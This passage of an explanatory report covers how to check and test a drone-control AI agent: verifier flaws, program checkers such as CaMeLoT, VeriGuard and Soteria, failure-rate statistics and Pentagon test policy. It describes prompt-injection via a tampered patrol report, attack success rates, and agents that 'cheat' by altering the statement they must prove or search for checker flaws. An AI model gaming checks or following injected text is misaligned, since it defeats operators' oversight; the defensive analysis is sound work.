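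### The eBPF verifier

Since 2014, a Linux feature called eBPF has let administrators load small programs into the running kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to drop hostile network traffic. A mistake in kernel code can crash the machine or give an intruder full control, so a part of the kernel called the verifier checks each of these programs before it runs.

The verifier simulates the program along each path it could take. For every value, it records whether the value is a number or a memory address, and what range it can have. Suppose a program reads entry `i` of a table with entries numbered 0 to 63. If the program hasn't tested `i`, the recorded range includes numbers above 63 and the verifier rejects the program. If the program stops whenever `i` is above 63, the range on the remaining path is 0 to 63 and the verifier allows the read. The verifier also rejects programs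 that use a value before setting it, call kernel functions outside an approved list, or might never end. It rejected all loops until 2019. It now accepts a loop if the simulation reaches the loop's end, but it rejects any program whose simulation exceeds one million instructions.

The verifier rejects some safe programs because it does not fully track how values relate to each other. Suppose a program adds `i` and `63 - i` and uses the sum as an index into a 64-entry table. The sum is always 63, but the verifier records a range of 0 to 63 for each number, calculates a range of 0 to 126 for the sum, and rejects the read. The programmer then has to add a test that can never fail. Programs with many branches can also exceed the instruction limit even though every path is safe.

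The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which checks programs before they run, has accepted dangerous ones. In a flaw published in 2017 (CVE-2017-16995), the verifier treated a certain number as -1, but when the program ran, the number was 4,294,967,295. The verifier therefore concluded that the program would never take one of its branches and didn't check the code there, so an attacker could put anything in that branch. In 2020, the researcher Manfred Paul took control of an Ubuntu Linux computer at a hacking contest by exploiting an error in how the verifier calculated ranges for 32-bit numbers (CVE-2020-8835). A similar error in other 32-bit operations followed in 2021 (CVE-2021-3490).

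In all three cases, the checker's model of the machine differed from the actual machine. One such error undermines the approval of every program, and an attacker who finds it can write a program to exploit it. The eBPF verifier has also grown as programmers wanted more features, and its main source file is now over 20,000 lines long. Many Linux distributions no longer let ordinary users load eBPF programs by default, so they don't rely on the verifier alone to stop hostile authors. A drone unit should likewise keep the checks inside its tools, even if every program has passed an admission check.

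### Three rules for the drone

Suppose the unit wants a checker to enforce these rules on every generated program:

- The box rule: no point on a route is inside the no-fly box.
- The recipient rule: images go only to recipients on the approved list.
- The one-drone rule: a program tasks at most one drone.

The checker runs before any tool does, so it has no coordinates and no list of free drones. It works with types, which are labels for the kind of value that a tool accepts or returns. The types for the drone's tools might look like this (again invented):

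```
get_zone("no-fly box")                  returns NoFlyBox
list_drones(status)                     returns at most 12 drones
plan_route(drone, place)                returns Route
plan_route(drone, place, avoid=NoFlyBox) returns SafeRoute
fly(drone, SafeRoute)
send(Images, to=Recipient)
```

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and Xu (2026) tested a more powerful version of this idea by having agents write programs in Scala 3, whose type checker can track what each piece of code may access. They report no significant loss in task performance.

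For the box rule, the checker traces the route backward from `fly`. In both bridge programs, the route came from `plan_route` with `avoid=box`, and `box` came from `get_zone("no-fly box")`, so the route is a `SafeRoute` and the programs pass. If the generator had left out `avoid=box`, the result would be an ordinary `Route` and the checker would reject the program. The proof depends on `plan_route` returning a route that avoids the box. Engineers have to establish that separately, and `fly` can confirm it by comparing each point of the finished route with the box.

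For the recipient rule, both programs name the intelligence cell, which is on the list. But suppose the operator wants the images to go to whoever requested them in the morning's patrol report:

```
who = extract(report, "name of requester")
send(images, to=who)
```

Here `who` is text that a quarantined model took from a document, not a `Recipient`, so the checker rejects the program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension of CaMeL co-written by researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, works through almost the same case. Its example program reads a message channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's address, and sends a message there. The checker marks the address as tainted, finds that it reaches the recipient field, and shows the generator the path that broke the rule so it can try again. The drone's generator could repair its program with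 a tool that looks up the name on the approved list and stops if the name is missing. Someone who had tampered with the report could still choose among the listed recipients.

For the one-drone rule, the checker counts how many different drones `fly` and `observe` might receive. A variable that the program sets once, outside any loop, counts as one drone. A variable that changes on each pass counts as many times as the loop can run. The program with `nearest` uses the same `drone` throughout, so the count is one. The program with `shortest` plans routes for up to 12 drones, but planning moves nothing, and its 60-pass loop always observes with `best.drone`. Its count is also one. The checker would reject this program, because the count is 12:

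```
for d in drones:
    fly(d, plan_route(d, bridge, avoid=box))
```

It would also reject this one, which is safe:

```
for d in drones:
    if d == drone:
        fly(d, route)
```

Only one drone can match the condition, but the simple count ignores conditions, so the result is again 12. The generator can replace all three lines with `fly(drone, route)`, so this false rejection would probably delay the program by a few seconds.

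### Why the language has to be small

No checker can give the right answer about every program in a general language such as Python. Suppose one could always tell whether a program will task two drones. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own text, tasks one drone if the answer is yes, and tasks two if the answer is no. The checker would be wrong about that program either way. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to show that no method can always tell whether a program will stop, and Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to practically every question about what programs do. A checker for a general language must therefore sometimes be wrong, run forever or give no answer. If safety depends on the checker, it should reject any program it can't prove safe.

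The problem doesn't arise in the drone's language because nobody can write the contrary program in it. The language has eight tools, none of which runs the checker, and every loop has a fixed limit. Each program therefore ends and has a finite number of paths, which a checker can in principle go through one by one. There may still be too many to check in practice, since each `if` can double the number and 20 of them can produce over a million. The unit would need to limit the length of programs and reject any that the checker can't finish checking in time.

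*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) allows no loops, so its checker would refuse the bridge program that sends images every minute. The unit would have to supply a tool that streams images by itself. Nikolaou and colleagues allow loops but ignore their conditions and assume the program might continue or stop at each pass. This covers everything the loop could do, plus some things it couldn't, so it blocks some safe programs.

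The program also has to be complete before it starts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that analysis in advance can't verify plans that an agent makes in response to what it finds during the run. If an agent writes its whole program first, as CaMeL does, a checker can examine the program before it runs. The tools haven't returned any values at that point, so some rules also need a check during the run.

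### Results with agents

In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), Meijer describes the general method as "generate, verify, then execute". He compares it to Java and .NET, which check a program's compiled code before running it. The article reports no trials, and Meijer notes that nobody had formally measured how writing a plan first affects an agent's success. In a later talk, *Return of the Theorem* (2026), he describes using automatic logic solvers to check agents' plans against formal business rules.

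VeriGuard, a system from Google, proves the correctness of a guard that checks an agent's actions, though it is sometimes described as verifying the actions themselves. A language model turns a written security request into a short Python policy, which serves as the guard, and a set of formal conditions (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, *VeriGuard*, 2025). A verification tool called Nagini proves that the policy meets the conditions. When the agent runs, the policy checks each proposed action.

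On a benchmark of attacks against agents, between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded without a defense, depending on the model. With VeriGuard, none succeeded, and the agents completed 57% to 85% of their tasks. For three of the four models, that was 9 to 15 percentage points below their results without any attack. When the researchers added VeriGuard's parts step by step, attacks fell to zero before they added the formal proof. A simpler guard, in which a language model judged each action directly, also stopped every attack, although its agents completed fewer tasks. The proof adds assurance that the policy matches its conditions, but the benchmark doesn't show that it stopped additional attacks. A language model still reads the live data and fills in the values that the policy checks, so a mistake there can make even a correct policy give the wrong result.

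CaMeLoT turns the agent's whole program into a diagram of states and possible steps, and a tool called nuXmv searches the diagram for a path that breaks a rule. Nikolaou and colleagues could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies this way. The other six depended on facts available only during the run, such as who can read a file. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about order, which CaMeL handles badly because it checks each call separately. The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for a computer security team, including one that isolated a machine without approval. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one.

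However, both systems completed only about half of 97 everyday tasks that involved no attacks. CaMeLoT completed 51 and CaMeL 49. Both blocked the same 17 tasks, and CaMeLoT blocked seven more that CaMeL completed. The researchers had mostly switched off the repair step, which might have allowed some of the blocked tasks to succeed. They also used a small model that often wrote programs that didn't do the task.

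Soteria combines a check of the whole plan with a monitor that checks each call. A language model writes a plan in a special-purpose language, and the verifier Dafny tries to prove that every path through it follows the rules. If the proof fails, the model gets the reason and up to eight more attempts. Tests by He and colleagues, using four models on 207 tasks in airline bookings, retail orders and file handling, found no rule violations. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent completed 88% of the airline tasks, compared with 56% for the best competing safeguard.

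The proof contributed less to these results than the monitor did. Plan verification alone reduced violations in the airline tasks only from 13 to 10 with one model and from 27 to 24 with another. Adding the monitor reduced them to zero. This is partly because Soteria normally gives the finished plan to a language model as guidance, and the model may depart from it. A drone interpreter would run exactly the program that passed, so advance proofs should matter more there. Soteria's higher completion rate is less certain than the main result suggests. In five repeated runs with a smaller model and fewer planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8% and its closest competitor 48.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

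| System | What it checks | Tasks completed | Unsafe behavior | Rejections of acceptable work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGuard | A policy in advance, then each action | 57–85% under attack | No attack succeeded | 5–9% of the actions it blocked in a separate web test |
| CaMeLoT | The whole program in advance | 51 of 97 | Caught all 7 unsafe plans | 24 of 97 ordinary tasks blocked |
| Soteria | The whole plan in advance, then each call | 88% of airline tasks with the best model | No violations in 207 tasks | 3 of 68 plans never passed in full, some perhaps unsafe |

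Soteria's delays look tolerable for watching a bridge. Its planning stage took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per exchange with the user, depending on the model, and about 5 to 8 seconds at the slow end. Checks on single actions can be much faster. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) measured less than 10 milliseconds per decision in early tests of a policy engine that runs outside the language model.

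None of these trials involved real vehicles or military users. Their rules are much more like the recipient rule than the box rule, because a booking system has nothing comparable to wind or a moving boundary.

### Rules and intentions

The main objection to this approach is that a proof shows only that a program satisfies the written rule, which may not capture what the commander wants. In Meijer's example, a user asks an agent to delete two files, `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The obvious rule is that both files must be gone afterward. A program that deletes every text file satisfies that rule, so a checker would correctly approve it. The rule must also require that all other files remain.

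The box rule has a fault of the same kind. Suppose the box extends from 2 to 4 kilometers east of the command post and from 0 to 3 kilometers north. A route with one point at (1, 1) and the next at (5, 1) has no point inside the box, but a drone flying straight between them would cross it. The rule should also cover the lines between points, with a margin for wind, and the flight home, which neither bridge program includes.

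Even with those corrections, a program that films the rail bridge instead of the road bridge would pass all three rules.

Supporters of machine checking can reply that the rules, unlike the programs, are fixed in advance. Pilots, lawyers and safety engineers can spend weeks on three rules and test them on past flights and deliberately bad programs, but nobody could give that much attention to 500 programs a day. Anyone who sketches the box on paper might notice the fault in the box rule, and correcting it once protects every later flight.

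This reply works well for prohibitions, which stay much the same from one request to the next, but is weaker for goals, because each request brings a new one. Careful people also make mistakes in rules. He and colleagues reviewed their 98 rules by hand, clause by clause, but when they audited the results, they still found that some rules were wrong or missing. Their count of zero violations therefore refers to the corrected rules, which the monitor itself enforced.

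CaMeLoT tries to narrow the gap by deriving extra rules from the request. A language model picks requirements from a fixed set of forms, such as "this action must happen" or "this action only after that one", and ordinary code translates them into logic. The model identified exactly the right required actions for 85 of the 97 everyday tasks. Such rules could catch a drone program that fails to send the images. But a language model chooses them anew for each request, so the argument about weeks of review doesn't apply to them. They are useful as an additional filter if the fixed rules still apply whatever the model proposes.

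### Evidence for the checker

The checker belongs to the enforcement layer, so it needs the conventional evidence for software of its criticality. The checker and the interpreter must read every program in the same way, and judging by the Linux flaws, this requirement needs the closest scrutiny. In the safest design, one piece of code reads the program text and gives the same result to both.

Engineers also need evidence for each guarantee the checker relies on, such as the one for `plan_route`. Soteria stops a task if a tool's result violates the tool's stated guarantee, because the proof no longer applies. The drone could also stop the task before takeoff, but in the air it would have to use one of its prepared fault responses.

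A proof that the checker is correct would help, but some parts would still have to be taken on trust. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents wrote checkers for the output of logic solvers, along with proofs that the checkers worked. The parts still taken on trust included compilers, the code that reads the input, and the written specifications. Independent tests found serious faults after the agents' own checks had passed. One checker had a valid proof but could still print the wrong verdict. A comparison test had passed without comparing anything because the file names were wrong.

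Testers can guard against such empty successes by breaking the checker on purpose. They might, for instance, remove its check on the recipient list and rerun the test suite. If the broken version passes, the suite is too weak. They also need many unsafe programs that the checker must reject, and ordinary ones that it should accept, to measure how often it wrongly blocks a program.

A generator that supplies its own proofs could prove the wrong statement. In *ProsaBuddy* (2026), agents write proofs about the timing of software. The system compares each submitted file with the original because an agent may "cheat", for example by changing the statement it has to prove. The drone agent's rules would have to be in files that the generator can't alter.

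An approval also has to expire when the program, the rules or the conditions it was based on change. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes that evidence should count only for the exact item and policy version examined, and that software should check this again just before the action. For the drone, the approval would record the program's fingerprint, the version of the rules and the current position of the box. If the box moved before takeoff, the program would have to go through the checker again. The system should also reject the program if the checker crashes or times out, as in the policy engine that Joshi and colleagues built.

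The repair step should be tested separately. A generator that gets an explanation for each rejection and eight more attempts is in effect searching for a program that passes. It will usually find a safe one, but it could also find an unsafe one that passes because of a flaw in the checker that no tester had thought of. The unit could run the generator against the checker for weeks with the tools disconnected, and have people examine the programs that passed only after several rejections.

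## Test evidence for a generator with unlimited outputs

A checker can prove that a drone program follows the written rules, but not that the drone will film the bridge the operator meant. To find out how often the generator correctly interprets what operators mean, a team has to give it many requests and judge the programs it writes. Operators can word requests in endless ways, so the team can only test a sample. A certifier then has to decide what can be inferred from the sample about the next request.

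### What testers normally take for granted

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for agents in general. They screened 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. A practice counted only if the document explained what testers examine, at which stage of a system's life, and against what criterion. They also interviewed a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices, and argue that agents weaken all eight.

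The agents they had in mind have more freedom than the drone agent because they remember earlier sessions, choose their own sources and delegate work to other agents. The drone agent writes one complete program per request, and the interpreter allows only eight tools. If the drone agent also keeps no memory between requests, several of the assumptions hold fairly well.

| Assumption | How it applies to the drone agent |
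|---|---|
| Behavior falls into classes, so one test can represent many cases | Weak, because two wordings of the bridge request can send different drones |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Weak when a program reads free text, such as a patrol report |
| The connected tools and systems are known before deployment | Holds while the interpreter allows only the eight tools |
| Repeated trials are independent results of a stable process | Holds for a frozen generator, if testers use different requests |
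| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Holds only if nobody can update the model unannounced |
| The objective stays fixed during the run | Holds, because the program can't change after it starts |
| Parts behave as tested once combined | Uncertain, because the quarantined model supplies values to the program |
| A person can understand the system and step in in time | Unknown until someone tests it with real operators |

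The first assumption causes the most trouble. In a scenario the researchers invented, an agent proposes two moves. A maintenance unit would change support areas, and the unit protecting the main attack would leave an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts cases by type would class both as "unit reassignment" and might test only the harmless one.

According to Richard and colleagues, the weakest part of the case for such a system is usually the argument that test results predict behavior in service. A team can complete every required test and still lack a good reason to expect the same results in later use.

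The researchers' conclusions are limited because they inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, without running any tests. They drew their interviewees from their own contacts, and classified programs may already have better methods. They also left human supervision for later work because assessing it requires experiments with people. That is a serious gap for the drone agent, since several of its safeguards depend on an operator noticing a mistake before approving a flight.

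### Ten claims that testers might support

The researchers found no public evidence that could support a broad claim about a whole agent system. They derived ten narrower claims and looked for methods that could provide evidence for each.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is trustworthy in one stated role and setting | Tests sampled from declared operating conditions, as for self-driving cars | Enemy behavior is hard to declare in advance |
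| Testers can recognize a bad plan even if the result looks fine | Step-by-step benchmarks and rules about the order of actions | Nobody can fully specify correct open-ended reasoning |
| Software checks high-consequence actions before they happen | Rule languages and formally verified policies | A mission goal is vaguer than a provable rule |
| Testers can tell a real change from normal variation | Repeated runs of one task, and monitoring of actions | A good average can hide unstable cases |
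| Testers can find what caused a change | Logs, replays, and controlled edits to memory | Logs show what happened but not always why |
| Corrections reach everything that used the wrong information | Rollback, and comparison with a frozen copy | Harm can build up before a correction arrives |
| Evidence about the parts also holds for the whole | Tests and attacks on the assembled system | Coverage is limited to the chosen scenarios |
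| Testers can observe the links between agents | Random changes to messages, and structured handovers | The handover standards are still emerging |
| Testers can trace a failure and see how it spreads | Deliberate faults, and checks at each handover | A well-formed but wrong message can pass |
| Testers can detect new behavior in the whole system | Measures of how behavior drifts over time | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

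The drone agent is easier to test than most agents on several of these points. For the first claim, the unit can limit the agent to one unarmed drone, one area and flights of up to two hours. For the second, testers can read the whole plan before anything moves, because the plan is the program. The admission check and the tools provide evidence for the third. The signed record of each run helps with replays, but a replay reproduces only what the system recorded. The claims about links between agents matter much less, because the drone agent has only two models and the program fixes what passes between them.

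Someone still has to judge whether each test program is right. A team might use another language model as the judge, but Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark in which no such judge did well on every type of task. They also cite an experiment in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, raised a judge's false positives by up to 90%. They recommend using these judges to explore and sort cases rather than to certify a system.

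### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the generator writes a wrong program with probability p, and the team tests it on n independent requests that represent normal use. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3 / n          (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
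```

After 3,000 clean runs, the team can rule out failure rates above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A unit that makes 200 requests a day could still get a wrong program every five days on average. The table shows what stricter targets would require.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time to collect them at 200 a day | Failures still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.5 days | Two a day |
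| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days | One every 5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 days | One every 50 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 41 years | One every 14 years |

One failure in the 3,000 runs raises the bound to about one in 630. If the team then corrects the generator's standing instructions, it has a new generator and must start counting again. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. If a team tries ten sets of instructions, each with a true failure rate of one in 1,000, and tests each set on fresh requests, there is about a 40% chance that at least one set completes 3,000 runs without a failure.

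The runs must also be independent. A team could reach 3,000 runs by giving the generator 30 requests 100 times each. If the generator always writes the same program for the same request, 99 of every 100 runs add no information, so the team has done only 30 tests and the bound is about one in ten.

Reviewers' mistakes weaken the result further. If reviewers notice only half of the faulty programs, 3,000 runs with no reported failures rule out only failure rates above one in 500. The test with planted faulty programs, described earlier, would show what share they miss.

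Simulation can produce the runs much faster than operations can. At 20 seconds each, three million simulated flights would take 100 machines about a week. This works well for rules that software can check, such as staying out of the no-fly box. But if a person has to decide whether each program does what the operator wanted, the work would take 50,000 hours even at one minute per program, or about 25 working years. The team would also need three million realistic requests, and requests written by a language model may differ from what tired operators type.

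In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA described the classic limit on test evidence in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For the most critical aircraft functions, engineers aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Ruling out a higher rate at 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a catastrophic failure, or over 340,000 years with one copy of the software.

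Butler and Finelli also rejected the idea of reducing testing by writing several versions of the software and assuming they fail independently. A drone team might have two generators answer each request and fly only if their programs agree. If each were wrong once in 1,000 requests and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on the same request only once in a million. But "the bridge" is ambiguous to both generators, so both may pick the rail bridge. Showing that their mistakes are unrelated would take about as much testing as this method was meant to save.

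### Attackers and model updates

The calculation assumes that future requests resemble the test requests. An attacker can break that assumption by looking for rare inputs that cause failures. Suppose one wording in ten million sends a drone to the wrong place. A set of three million random tests would have about a three in four chance of missing it. But an attacker who found that wording and got an operator to paste it into a request could make the drone fail every time.

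The generator does not receive the patrol report, so tampering with the report affects the quarantined model instead. Tests with unaltered reports provide no evidence about how the system handles altered ones. The team needs separate attack tests and should describe their results by the effort involved, such as "four testers found nothing in two weeks". A failure rate would not be meaningful, because the attacker decides how often to attack.

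The two models also need testing together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two supposedly safe models, compared with less than 3% of the time by attacking them separately. The attacker chose how to combine the models, which is easier than attacking a fixed system, but the result is still a good reason not to rely on separate tests.

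A model update also breaks the assumption, because the 3,000 clean runs came from the old model. The team can save some work by giving both models the same requests and reviewing only the programs that differ. If 5% differ, the team reviews 150 programs instead of 3,000. But this only shows that the new model handles the old requests, so the team should add new requests too.

Frequent updates limit how much of this evidence a unit can collect for each version of the generator. A unit with 200 requests a day collects 1,400 in a week. If it replaces the generator weekly and relies only on those requests, it cannot show that the failure rate is below about one in 470, even if nothing goes wrong. With daily updates, the limit is about one in 67. Army Cyber Command's agents, which are retrained daily and weekly, would need large automated tests before each update.

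### The department's test rules

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the testing that engineers do while they build a system. It concedes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in input can change the output. It recommends involving testers early, writing testable requirements, and supplementing physical tests with formal methods such as mathematical proofs. It describes AI written as ordinary code as "just software", to which normal testing applies. The enforcement layer fits that description. The guidebook leaves the particular problems of testing generative AI, such as the drone agent's generator, to future editions.

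Operational testing comes later and examines whether a system works for its real users in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains binding procedures for AI-enabled systems. Several would suit the drone agent well:

- Testers must keep a separate set of test data that developers never see. It must represent real operations, include new kinds of cases and allow for erroneous inputs.
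- The program manager must define what will trigger new tests after fielding.
- The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in the system or its environment.
- Test organizations must support ways to disengage the system or return it to an earlier version.

For the drone agent, the hidden data would be requests that the generator's developers had never seen, each with an agreed description of an acceptable flight. Secrecy matters because developers who know the requests can adjust the standing instructions until the agent passes on all of them.

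The manual explicitly excludes generative AI until suitable test procedures mature. This exclusion holds even though the manual requires test plans to consider "hallucinations", a fault usually associated with generative models. A team could follow the manual voluntarily, but the department's general rules for testing software and weapons would still apply.

Both documents appear to be current. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed the manual in July 2026, with no changes. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which runs to April 2026, lists the February 2025 guidebook and no replacement. The department has since added the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) for systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

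The Government Accountability Office reported that as of March 2026 the department planned to revise its policies on testing weapons. Congress has also required a steering committee of senior officials to develop policy on evaluating AI, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*.

### An assurance case for the drone agent

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose building one for each military AI system. The main claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will do its job without unacceptable risk throughout its service. They want a single case because separate reviews can each approve a system and still miss a fault that none of them covers. The drone agent could easily have this problem, since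 the authorizing official isn't responsible for the model's accuracy and the airworthiness officials don't check who receives the images.

Suppose the unit uses the agent only to watch places inside its own area, with one unarmed drone at a time, and never to choose targets. Its case could rest on four claims. (The figures and time limits are invented.)

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Expires when |
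|---|---|---|---|
| No flight enters the no-fly box | Tests of the `fly` tool and the flight monitor, and measurements from real flights | Every flight goes through both, whatever the program contains | The tool, the monitor or the aircraft changes, or the box's coordinates are out of date |
| Images go only to approved recipients | Code review and tests of the `send` tool | No program can send images any other way | The tool changes, or someone edits the list without review |
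| At most one request in 1,000 causes a flight the operator didn't want | 3,000 different requests with no failures | The requests came from the same operators, area and tasks | Either model, the instructions or the tools change, the unit takes on new tasks, or 90 days pass |
| Operators usually spot a wrong route before takeoff | Trials with planted mistakes | The trials matched a normal shift in workload and display | The workload rises or the display changes |

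The first two arguments are the strongest because they don't depend on which program the generator writes. The third depends on how representative its sample of 3,000 requests is. If the requests came from a quiet month, they may not represent a week of heavy fighting, when operators type faster and ask for unusual things. The fourth involves human supervision, which Richard and colleagues left for later work, so the unit would have to run its own experiments.

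An expiry condition is useful only if something happens when the unit meets it. The unit could program the interpreter to accept only fixed, reviewed templates once the third claim expires. Operators could still send a drone to the bridge, but the generator could not write new programs until the team renewed the evidence.

Monitoring should show whether the claims still hold between renewals. At 200 requests a day, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would cause about six unwanted flights in 30 days. At that rate, the count would reach 12 by chance in only about 2% of 30-day periods, so 12 would be a reasonable alarm threshold. But the alarm would be slow to detect a change, because even if the failure rate doubled, the count would reach 12 in only about half of the periods.

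The team can detect some changes sooner by rerunning a few hundred of the original test requests every night. If the generator is repeatable and a request produces a different program, something in the installation has changed, even if nobody declared it. The team should also look for live requests that lead to untested combinations of tools, because the test sample may not cover these requests.

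The case must name an owner for the residual risk who has the authority to switch the agent off. The unit's commander would be a sensible choice for a surveillance agent, but the rules on formal risk acceptance may require a more senior official for anything more dangerous. The owner would accept in writing the risk of up to one unwanted flight in 1,000 requests, of attacks that the testers didn't find, and of operators no longer looking at the map. Any successor should have to read the case and sign again.

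### The dispute over speed

The department's leaders want to field systems quickly and learn from their use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in November 2025 that "speed to delivery is now our organizing principle". He also said the department meant to accept more risk in acquisition to reduce risk in operations, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The reasoning is that troops also face danger while they wait for better equipment. A January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release and creates a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements not set by law.

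There are good technical arguments for collecting some evidence in service. Real operators make more representative requests than a test team can invent, and the drone unit would gather 3,000 of them in 15 days. The Department of Defense's research and engineering office regards comprehensive testing and fixed configurations as unrealistic for AI-enabled systems, although the department still wants independent evidence. Richard and colleagues also expect part of the evidence to come from monitoring after deployment.

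Critics say the department has weakened the people who would collect and judge that evidence. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether weapons work, to cut its civilian positions from 126 to 30. It had 45 by September. The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024, about two per position, and 173 a year later, nearly four per position. GAO found that some programs left the office's list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. It warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults but, as Military Times notes, identified no case of this.

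AI oversight is also thinly staffed. As of February 2026, the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

The public can now see less of the test results as well. On July 30, 2026, the test office moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports to a restricted network. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) quotes the department's explanation that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The concern is plausible, but Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the law requires the office to publish these reports online, and two members of Congress objected that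 publication helps ensure serious faults get fixed. The restriction also makes it harder for outside researchers to study military testing as Richard and colleagues did.

Not all critics want the old procedures back. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say that removing barriers to AI was long overdue. They object that the department increased the number of AI suppliers approved for its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in evaluation staff and facilities. They add that operators won't trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, so rushed testing can slow adoption. GAO has also proposed a middle course, in which testers help plan programs from the start and test in repeated rounds.

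In 30 days, three full-time reviewers could read 3,000 of the drone agent's programs at ten minutes each. If they found no mistakes and missed none, this would support a claim that the failure rate is no more than one in 1,000, but not a claim of one in a million. The result would be more credible if the reviewers didn't work for the supplier or for the officer whose deadline depended on it.
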